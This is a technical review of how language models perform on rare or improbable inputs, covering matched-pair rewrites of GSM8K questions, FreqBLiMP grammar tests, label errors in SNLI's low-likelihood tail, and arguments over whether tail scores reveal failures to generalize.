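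As of December 2026, unfamiliar wording still causes errors in some recent models, but nobody has published an estimate of how much output probability affects the leading ones. The original tasks may no longer be hard enough to measure this effect. A model can avoid predicting each letter of an unlikely sentence if it decodes the cipher by writing and running a short program, which McCoy and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy. If accuracy is close to 100% on both likely and unlikely text, the number of reasoning tokens may be a more useful measure.

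### The same question in common and rare words

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) studied rare inputs in school mathematics. The researchers started with the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question twenty times, ten times in simpler, more common words and ten times in more complex, less common ones. The researchers kept the rewrites with the highest and lowest word frequencies. Three annotators compared these with the original, and a question stayed in the dataset only if all three were sure the meaning was the same. This left 738 pairs.

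| Model | Common wording | Rare wording | Relative error increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.54% | 63.55% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.70% | 60.70% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.75% | 80.49% | 73% |

All three models lost about eight points, or roughly 60 questions. Llama's errors increased the most in relative terms because it made the fewest to begin with. Lu and colleagues also found losses in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

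They also report that whenever a model answered the rare version of a question correctly, it also answered the common version correctly. This is surprising because a model's answers usually vary a little with any change of wording, so one would expect at least a few questions to be answered correctly only in the rare version. The result therefore needs replication.

The study measures only one kind of rarity. The frequency of a question x with K words is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

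frequency(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

This measure does not depend on word order, so it cannot detect an unusual construction made of ordinary words. It can also miss a single rare word among common ones.

Zipf values, a logarithmic scale of word frequency, make this easier to see. Each point on the scale is a factor of ten, and a value of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. Taking the geometric mean of frequencies is the same as averaging Zipf values. Four words with values of 6, 6, 6 and 2 average 5, the same as four words with values of 5. But the word with a value of 2 occurs only about once in ten million words, and a reader who doesn't know it may be unable to answer the question.

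The rewriting instruction asked for words that were both less common and more complex. Annotators checked that the two versions had the same meaning, but one could still be harder to read, so some of the eight-point loss may come from the harder style rather than the rarer words. The loss must still come from the wording in some way, because the mathematics and the answer were the same in both versions.

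### Grammar with rare words

White and Arase found much smaller effects with words that were often far rarer. They started from BLiMP, a test of English grammar with 67 patterns. Each item is a pair of sentences such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase rebuilt every pattern with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency ranges, with 1,000 pairs per pattern in each range. The common words had Zipf values between 3.5 and 5.5. Most of the rarest words had values between 1.2 and 2.2, so they occur between once in 6 million and once in 63 million words.

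As expected, rarer words made the sentences less probable. The log-probability per word fell by an average of 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. If these are natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less probable on average, and the log-likelihood of an eight-word sentence would fall by about 21. A drop of that size would move many sentences from the head of a likelihood ranking to the tail.

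Accuracy hardly changed from the common range to the rarest. The seven pretrained models lost between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B, from 78.1% to 77.5%) and 2.6 points (Gemma-4-31B, from 78.6% to 76.0%). Rare words made both sentences in a pair less probable by similar amounts, so the grammatical one usually remained more probable.

The word combinations were also highly unusual. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words from their sentences, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The collection lacked 17.7% of the pairs from the common range and 86.3% of those from the rarest range. Yet the models' average accuracy was only 1.5 points lower in the rarest range than in the common one.

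The average is small, but the differences between grammatical patterns are large. The table shows results from the method that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", averaged over six pretrained models.

| What the model has to get right | Accuracy with common words | Change with the rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Whether a verb can be passive | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
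| Whether a verb agrees with its subject when another noun comes between them | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

The large losses occur where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. To tell that "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" is grammatical, a reader has to know that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun and therefore a woman. "Splicers weren't flounced" is wrong because "flounce" normally takes no object. Agreement is easier because the ending of a word usually shows whether it is singular or plural, even if the word is unfamiliar. Common words can even make agreement harder to judge. "The man bags" looks like an unfinished phrase about luggage because "bags" is both a noun and a verb.

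Three native speakers who judged a sample of the pairs also had more difficulty with rare words. On the patterns where the models had declined, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest, excluding pairs they could not decide on. Undecided responses rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and with the rarest words the most common reason was an unknown word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two people had chosen the intended sentence, the models' decline on these patterns shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear items accounted for some of the decline.

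A likelihood ranking cannot distinguish between these cases. It would rank a sentence with a rare plural noun as low as one with "bhikkhuni", although the rare word makes only one of them harder for the models.

This result differs from that of LongTail-Swap, on which small models were 16 to 21 points less accurate with rare words. The difference probably comes from how often the words occurred in the models' training text. Algayres and colleagues built each test from the same text that the models had trained on, so they knew exactly how often every word had occurred. The rarest words in their test of meaning had occurred only once, and some word forms in their grammar tests had never occurred. In a training set of ten trillion words, a word with a Zipf value of 1.2 would occur about 160,000 times. A large model may therefore have seen even the rarest words in FreqBLiMP very often, although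 readers rarely see them.

Researchers who know a model's training text can determine what is rare for that model. Swapping words between sentences prevents a model from using word frequency to identify the correct version, because the correct and incorrect versions contain the same words.

In both studies, performance fell most on tasks that test meaning. The small models' accuracy fell by 29 to 32 points on word meaning but by only 8 to 13 points on agreement. Algayres and colleagues supplied some of the missing knowledge by putting a training sentence containing the rare word in front of each test sentence. This raised accuracy on meaning by about five points for words that had occurred fewer than eight times, but usually lowered it for more frequent words.

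A model can also use a word without being able to define it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes small models compressed by storing their parameters less precisely. Heavy compression reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at defining rare words by 14.1%, with no significant change for common words. Some of the compressed models still wrote rare words they could no longer define.

### Rare wording and rare facts

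A likelihood ranking doesn't distinguish questions with unusual wording, which are harder to interpret, from questions about obscure subjects, which are harder to answer. The difference matters because a model can look up a missing fact only after interpreting the question.

McCoy and colleagues tested factual recall by asking for the birthdays of public figures. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most on web pages and 23% of the time for those mentioned least. They had expected this to be the largest effect of input probability in their study. No rule leads from a name to a birthday, so a model can give the right date only if it learned that date from text about the person. Input probability had little or no effect on tasks such as reversing a sentence, where one rule works for all inputs.

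More recent models recall far more. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without web access, on 1,094 questions written from web pages of the kind that developers usually filter out of training data. For each question, reliable sources give two different answers. Mother Teresa's birthday, for example, appears as both August 26 and August 27, 1910. A model failed a question if it gave neither answer or added a wrong one. The three strongest models, Kimi-K3, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5, failed only 2% to 3% of the questions, but they gave both answers on only 50% to 52%. Smaller models did far worse, and the smallest, with around two billion parameters, failed more than 70%.

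Rare names might cause problems even when a model does not have to remember any facts. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small models facts in the prompt, such as a person's name and place of birth, and asked for a short description. For little-known subjects, the models' perplexity was almost always higher, and their descriptions tended to be less similar in meaning to human ones. The higher perplexity is weak evidence of a problem, because a rare name is improbable however well the model uses it. The lower similarity is more relevant, though it varied between models and languages.

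A researcher who wants to test rare wording should remove items that require outside facts, or supply the facts in the prompt. BoolQ already supplies them in a passage with each question.

### What matched pairs add

Lu and colleagues' rewritten questions are matched pairs, which can answer a question that a ranking of existing examples cannot. In a ranking, the common and rare items are different problems. Rare SPIDER questions are longer and need more complicated queries, and even careful controls may leave other differences. In a matched pair, the problem and the answer stay the same while the wording changes. For n pairs, the effect of the wording is

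effect = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the model answers the common version of question i correctly and 0 if it does not, and rᵢ is the same for the rare version. Difficult problems cancel out, because a problem that the model fails in both versions adds nothing to the sum. For DeepSeek-V3, the sum was 59 over 738 pairs, which gives the loss of 8.0 points.

FreqBLiMP is less tightly controlled. Its common and rare sentences follow the same grammatical pattern but are separate samples, not rewrites of each other. A rare sentence may therefore be odd in ways its common counterparts are not, so only the averages are comparable.

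Matched pairs also need a control for the rewriting itself. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment on a graduate economics exam in which adding misleading material lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although the problem and its answer stayed the same. A change that doesn't involve rarity can therefore lower accuracy as much as rare words do. Lu and colleagues partly control for this by comparing two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. But the rare version may be further from the original wording, which models could have seen in training. A second pair of rewrites, equally far from the original and equally common, would show how much accuracy changes from rewording alone.

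Making the pairs also takes more work than ranking existing text. People had to read all the candidates, and only 56% of the GSM8K questions were kept. Those questions are the ones that are easy to reword, and few people would write a school problem in the elaborate style of the rare versions. A ranking selects text that people actually wrote, including oddities that nobody would think to add.

Researchers could combine the two methods by rewriting the tail of an existing dataset in common words, keeping each example's length and answer the same. Suppose a model's accuracy is 91% on the head, 82% on the tail and 86% on the rewritten tail. The wording would then account for four points of the nine-point gap, and the other five would come from whatever the rewriting left unchanged, such as the subject or a difficult inference. Nobody seems to have published such a test. People would need to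 check the rewritten examples, but only the few hundred or few thousand in the tail.

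## The argument for held-out tests of rare utterances

Godbole and Jia encourage anyone who publishes a benchmark to release a likelihood split alongside the usual random one. Their reasoning has six steps, some of which they leave unstated:

1. Systems in use meet many rare utterances.
2. No training set covers all of them.
3. Ordinary test sets contain too few of them, so ordinary scores mislead.
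4. Low likelihood under a language model picks them out.
5. A system that fails on them has failed to generalize.
6. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on the tail beside accuracy on a random split.

The claim that no training set is complete is nearly certain. The claim that failure shows missing generalization is the weakest.

### Premise 1: systems in use meet many rare utterances

Most sentences of more than a few words are new, as the counts by LeBrun and by Merrill and their colleagues showed, so a system with many users constantly receives text that nobody has written before. But this is as true of the head of a dataset as of its tail. The argument needs a narrower claim, that a substantial share of what users write resembles the *tail*. If w is that share, then

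overall error = (1 − w) × error on the head + w × error on the tail

Suppose system A gets 4% of the head and 24% of the tail wrong, and system B gets 5% and 20% wrong.

| Tail's share of use | Overall error, system A | Overall error, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.75% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 9.5% |

B's error on the tail is 20% in every row, but its overall error ranges from 5.75% to 9.5%, so no one can predict overall error from the tail score alone. Even with both scores for both systems, a reader can't tell which system is better without knowing w.

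The dataset can't be used to estimate w, because whoever builds the split chooses the size of the tail. A dataset's tail also differs from the tail of real use. Students wrote SPIDER's questions and online workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses specifically for those datasets. BoolQ uses Google searches, but only yes/no questions that a Wikipedia passage can answer.

The operator of a system could estimate w from usage logs by taking a random sample of questions, scoring them with the same model and prompt as the dataset, and counting how many fall below the split's cut-off. If 300 out of 1,000 do, w is about 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The operator would still have to check some of the system's answers, because improbable questions in the logs may be easier or harder than those in the dataset. Users very plausibly write many unusual things, but Godbole and Jia don't report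 how many of users' questions fall below the cut-off, and nobody seems to have published such a count for a likelihood split.

### Premise 2: no training set covers all of them

A system may be able to handle a sentence missing from its training set if the set contains similar ones, but adding more data of the same kind doesn't always provide them. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small networks from scratch to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, a noun with a prepositional phrase occurred only as an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate." In the test sentences, it was the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The networks got 2.1% of the test sentences right. When the researchers added 60% more training sentences with the same structures but different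 words, accuracy was 1.7%.

Current language models, by contrast, are exposed to rare structures and words in pretraining. Moisio and colleagues cite work by Jabbar and others in which pretrained models passed this test easily because their pretraining data contained the structure. By the earlier estimate, a training set of ten trillion words would also contain even very rare words many thousands of times.

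So the premise holds for whole sentences, but rare utterances that were largely unfamiliar to the models of 2022 may be familiar to current ones.

### Premise 3: ordinary test sets contain too few of them

A random test set contains rare utterances in the same proportion as the dataset. Its score is therefore misleading only if rare utterances are more common in use than in the dataset, or if the reader wants to know how the system performs on them in particular.

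Godbole and Jia think the usual ways of collecting data over-sample common inputs. They point to question-answering datasets built only from popular web pages or frequent searches. A random split of such a dataset can't test how a system handles an obscure page or an infrequent search, and neither can a likelihood split if the dataset contains almost none of these. Godbole and Jia accept that in such cases the only remedy may be to write new examples.

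There is good evidence that ordinary test scores overestimate performance on new text, even when it is quite similar to the standard test set. Søgaard and colleagues checked how easily a simple classifier could tell apart their samples for part-of-speech tagging. It distinguished the standard development set from the standard test set with 64% accuracy, and from another agency's news with 69% accuracy. The other agency's news was only slightly easier to recognise, but the tagger did clearly worse on it. These results do not support the claim that a shortage of rare utterances is why ordinary scores are too high, because the samples also differed in other ways.

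Researchers can measure accuracy on rare examples without a new split by scoring the rare examples in a random test set separately. This works fairly well when the tail of rare examples is large, but the estimate becomes imprecise when the tail is narrow. A random SNLI test set of 10,000 pairs contains only about 350 from the least probable 3.5%, so an accuracy of 83% on them has a standard error of 2.0 points. If all 10,000 pairs come from the tail, the standard error is 0.4 points.

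This argument supports putting more rare examples in the test set, but it doesn't justify removing nearly all of them from the training set, which a likelihood split also does. A researcher could hold out half of the rare examples for testing and keep the other half in the training set.

### Premise 4: low likelihood picks them out

Godbole and Jia suppose that a language model learns which small details of language are rare because this helps it predict text. If so, nobody has to list those details by hand. Their held-out sets contain extra rare words, which supports this idea. A model's likelihood estimates for rare text are distorted, but the resulting ranking of utterances is still mostly usable.

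Text that is rare for a language model may be common among some speakers. Everyday sentences in a minority dialect may fall in the low-likelihood tail just because GPT-2's training data contained little of that dialect. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happens in a likelihood split.

Including dialects in a test is good, since their speakers also need a system that works. But a single tail score can hide how badly the system works for them. A tail error of 20% could mean 20% for everyone, or 50% for a dialect that makes up a tenth of the tail and about 17% for everyone else.

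*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes chest X-ray models that improved overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Likelihood can't identify such groups, so researchers who want to know how well a system serves the speakers of a dialect need information about who wrote each example.

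### Premise 5: failure shows missing generalization

A model's answer can be marked wrong because the dataset's label is wrong, because the training data gave it no way to learn the necessary skill, or because the example is hard for everyone. Human annotators agree less on SNLI's tail, which suggests that at least some of the gap has causes other than poor generalization.

Godbole and Jia list several mistakes that RoBERTa-large made on the length-controlled fine-tuned split of SNLI. The table shows four of them with shortened premises.

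| Premise, shortened | Hypothesis | Dataset's label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martial artists perform for an outdoor crowd | "There is a crown outdoors." | entailment | neutral |
| A man in a tie speaks into a microphone | "High winds will interfere with microphone recording." | entailment | neutral |
| Technicians work underground | "People work underground while dinosaurs attacked" | neutral | contradiction |
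| A boy rides a zip line | "A exciting adventure!" | entailment | neutral |

"Crown" is a typing error for "crowd", and the model's answer is correct for the sentence as written. The premise about the microphone doesn't mention wind, so "neutral" looks better than the dataset's label. A reader could defend either answer in the dinosaur example. Only the zip line example looks like the kind of failure the test is meant to find, and answering it correctly depends on knowing that zip lines are exciting. Godbole and Jia chose these examples to illustrate types of error, and ambiguous or incorrect labels caused only a small fraction of the errors they read.

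### Why wrong labels should collect in SNLI's tail

SNLI's scoring prompt includes the label, which gives mislabelled pairs a lower score. Write q for the premise, h for the hypothesis and y for the label. For a model with consistent probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

log p(h | q, y) = log p(h | q) + log p(y | q, h) − log p(y | q)

The term log p(h | q) measures how unusual the hypothesis is after the premise, which is what the split is supposed to measure. The term log p(y | q, h) measures how well the label fits the pair. The last term hardly varies, because workers wrote one hypothesis of each type for every caption.

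If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.05, the wrong label lowers the score by log(0.9 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Differences in score between hypotheses can be several times as large, so mislabelled pairs should be over-represented in the tail without making up all of it.

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) looked for errors using only how well each label fit its pair. They took the SNLI pairs with five annotations and replaced 5% of the labels with ones that dissenting annotators had chosen. They fine-tuned language models on the task and ranked unseen pairs by −log p(y | q, h), averaging the probabilities of three models. The top 5% of pairs contained 46% of the planted errors, and the top 10% contained 68%. A random selection would have found 5% and 10%. But more than half of the pairs in the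 top 5% had correct labels, so a low probability is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

If a model agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowers its measured accuracy by 0.8 points. To explain all of ELECTRA-large's 8.4-point loss on SNLI, the tail would need about 10.5 percentage points more wrong labels than a random test set. That seems too many, since most of the estimates Chong and colleagues cite for wrong labels in common benchmarks are 1–5%. But a rise from 5% to 10% would explain four points, nearly half of the loss.

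*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) warns that consistent mislabelling also makes evaluations of language models unreliable. Chong and colleagues give an example from tagging words in tweets, where about a fifth of the labels were crowd workers' mistakes. A model trained on these labels scored 89.3% against the same kind of labels but 82.0% against experts' labels, because it had learned the workers' mistakes and its score rose when it repeated them. A random split of SNLI could inflate a model's score in the same way, while a likelihood split gives the model less opportunity to learn such mistakes if most of them are in the tail.

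Leaving the label out of the SNLI prompt would avoid this problem, but the score would no longer measure how unusual a hypothesis is for its class.

### Whether the training data make the test learnable

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair only if the training data suffice for the generalization it requires. Otherwise a failure may be due to a gap in the data that no model could overcome. Their definition uses a very simple learner that treats each problem as a tree of operations and memorises the result of each operation for every input it sees. The training data are fair if this learner can solve the whole task.

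They illustrate this with eight logical sentences, built from true (T) and false (F), the arrow ⇒ for "if … then", the sign ¬ for "not", and an operator ε that changes nothing. Four of the sentences are enough for training:

- T ⇒ εF
- T ⇒ ¬F
- F ⇒ ¬T
- F ⇒ εT

These training sentences show the learner what ¬ and ε do to each value and what ⇒ does with all four combinations of values. It can work out the unseen sentence T ⇒ ¬T because it has learned that ¬T is F and has seen the result of T ⇒ F. Without the training sentence T ⇒ ¬F, it would never have seen the result of T ⇒ T and couldn't evaluate T ⇒ εT.

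Geiger and colleagues later built much larger inference datasets that were fair in this sense. Standard networks still failed on them. Only networks designed to process matching parts of the two sentences together did well, and even those made mistakes. When we know the data are sufficient, such failures are evidence against the model.

Nobody can draw trees like this for ordinary SNLI or BoolQ examples, and Godbole and Jia concede that they can't guarantee that the training set covers every skill the tail requires. They argue that their test is still more likely to be fair than one that relies on a separate round of annotation, because all their examples come from one collection protocol.

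The reply is reasonable for anything that depends on the protocol, such as the format, the instructions and what annotators meant by "neutral". It doesn't apply to a word or fact that occurs only in the held-out examples. If no training pair mentions Lincoln Logs, a model can only have learned what they are from pretraining. The constraint on SQL elements partly protects SPIDER from this problem.

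Moisio and colleagues accept that the condition set by Geiger and colleagues is sufficient for a fair test, but think it is too strict to be necessary. People can understand a sentence with a long, elaborate subject of a form they have never seen, so we can reasonably expect the same of a model. Jabbar and colleagues disagree and regard the test with prepositional phrases in the subject as badly posed.

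Experiments by Moisio and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training data matters a great deal. No training sentence had a prepositional phrase in the subject. Networks trained on the original dataset got none of the test sentences right. Accuracy rose to 32% when the training data also included phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects, but was only 0.2% when these phrases appeared only as subjects. The 32% is an average over runs that varied widely (standard deviation 17.6 points), but the same kind of network clearly could generalize with some training sets and not with others.

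A likelihood split probably makes the training data less varied, since it removes the most unusual examples. Failure on the tail therefore shows only that a particular model did not generalize from a particular training set, and the same model might have done so with more varied data.

A good score can also be misleading. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They ranked the models by how little each relied on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near words from the question. They then compared this ranking with the models' order on several test sets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

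| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

Two of the tests on unfamiliar data were much worse at revealing shortcuts than the ordinary test. The researchers attribute this partly to shortcuts that the datasets share. A likelihood split should be especially prone to this problem, because both of its parts come from the same dataset. Using data collected under a single protocol makes the test fairer, but it also preserves the annotators' habits. A model given only SNLI's hypotheses still classified 64.6% of the low-likelihood tail correctly.

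### Premise 6: researchers should report both scores

If the models with the best ordinary scores always had the best tail scores, the second score would add little to a comparison. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such a pattern for images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy on images that differed in source or condition. The results were close to a straight line of the form

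Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.44, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy would have 80% shifted accuracy, and a model with 95% would have about 89%. In nine of the ten main comparisons, the line explained at least 94% of the variation.

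A recent result for language models looks similar. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, measured by how consistent a model's answers were. But much of this correlation comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. On IMDB, a set of movie reviews, every model was 95% to 97% accurate, while robustness ranged from 81% to 94%.

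In the published likelihood splits, a straight line through the accuracies on the random and fine-tuned splits explains 99% of the variation among the four SPIDER models, 95% on BoolQ and 67% on SNLI. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the lower figure for SNLI is unsurprising because all four random-split accuracies are within 1.4 points of each other. RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-base tied on the random splits but were 2.3 points apart on the tail. A tail score is therefore most useful for comparing models when their ordinary scores are nearly equal, as they often are on old benchmarks.

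The line also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one in images of tissue from different hospitals, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues trained a more varied set of models on the same images and found that, beyond a certain point, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the new hospital. They found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, and suggest that earlier studies missed them by testing models that were too alike. They also found an inverse pattern in the existing literature on three benchmarks for the same kind of task as SNLI. All three involved severe shifts, whereas question-answering data with milder shifts showed the usual positive relation.

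Pooling different examples can also hide a subset on which the models rank differently. Suppose that in a tail of 1,000 pairs, 700 are merely unusual and 300 contain a telltale word that points to the wrong label. Model A gets 90% of the unusual pairs and 40% of the misleading ones right, or 750 in all. Model B gets 80% and 55% right, or 725 in all. A has the better tail score although it relies more on the telltale words. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. In some cases, over half of the shifted test set belonged to a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to score lower.

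Other papers support this. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the straight-line relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to test sets that leave out the harmful shifts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation when the data contain misleading clues. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the relation negative, which is another reason to check the labels.

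Most of these exceptions depend on clues that help on ordinary data and mislead elsewhere. A likelihood split weakens such clues without reversing them, so tail scores will probably follow ordinary scores fairly closely. Reporting both is then mainly useful for showing how many errors a system makes on unusual inputs, and less often for showing which system is best.

Another objection is that nobody building a real system would discard the rare training examples. Doing so could harm people whose language is already scarce in the data. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 examples are in a minority dialect, and 1,600 of those are among the 10,000 least probable. A likelihood split that holds out those 10,000 leaves 400 dialect examples for training, compared with about 1,800 in a random split of the same size.

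Holding rare examples out of training does no harm if researchers use the split only to compare training methods and then train the final system on all the data. But the held-out examples can't test that final system, because it has been trained on them. For this reason among others, new data are better when researchers can collect them. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independently collected test sets, with deliberately biased splits as a substitute when this isn't possible. Godbole and Jia also present their splits as a supplement to other tests.

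### What a defensible report contains

A report of a tail result should give the ordinary and tail scores, the standard error of each, and the tail's fraction of the dataset. If the tail's share of real use is unknown, the report should state this and give the overall error for several plausible shares. It should also give the same tail examples' accuracy under a model trained on a random sample of equal size, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the tail is difficult or just unfamiliar to the model.

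People who can't see the models' answers should check the labels on a random sample of tail examples and a random sample of ordinary ones, including some that the models got right. Correcting labels only where one model disagreed with them can raise that model's score but not lower it. Chong and colleagues warn that using a language model to clean test data may favour the models most similar to it.

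For models that write long answers, test results should separate wrong answers from missing ones. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recommend recording whether a response finished and contained a readable answer before judging whether it was correct. This matters especially for rare text, because o1 tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable. A tight length limit might therefore cut off more answers to rare items, and a single accuracy figure would make this look like poor generalization.

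The report should break the tail down by length and, where the information exists, by dialect or other group. Larson and Shah also recommend splitting the data in more than one way, because which method is hardest varies by dataset. The table applies the main items to the published result for ELECTRA-large on SNLI's fine-tuned split.

| Item | ELECTRA-large on SNLI |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on random splits | 91.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three splits |
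| Accuracy on the tail | 82.6%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points |
| Definition of the tail | The least probable 3.5% under fine-tuned GPT-2-medium, balanced by label |
| Accuracy on the tail after training on a random sample | Not reported |
| Share of wrong labels in the tail | Not measured |
| Accuracy by dialect or other group | Not reported |
| Tail's share of real use | Unknown |
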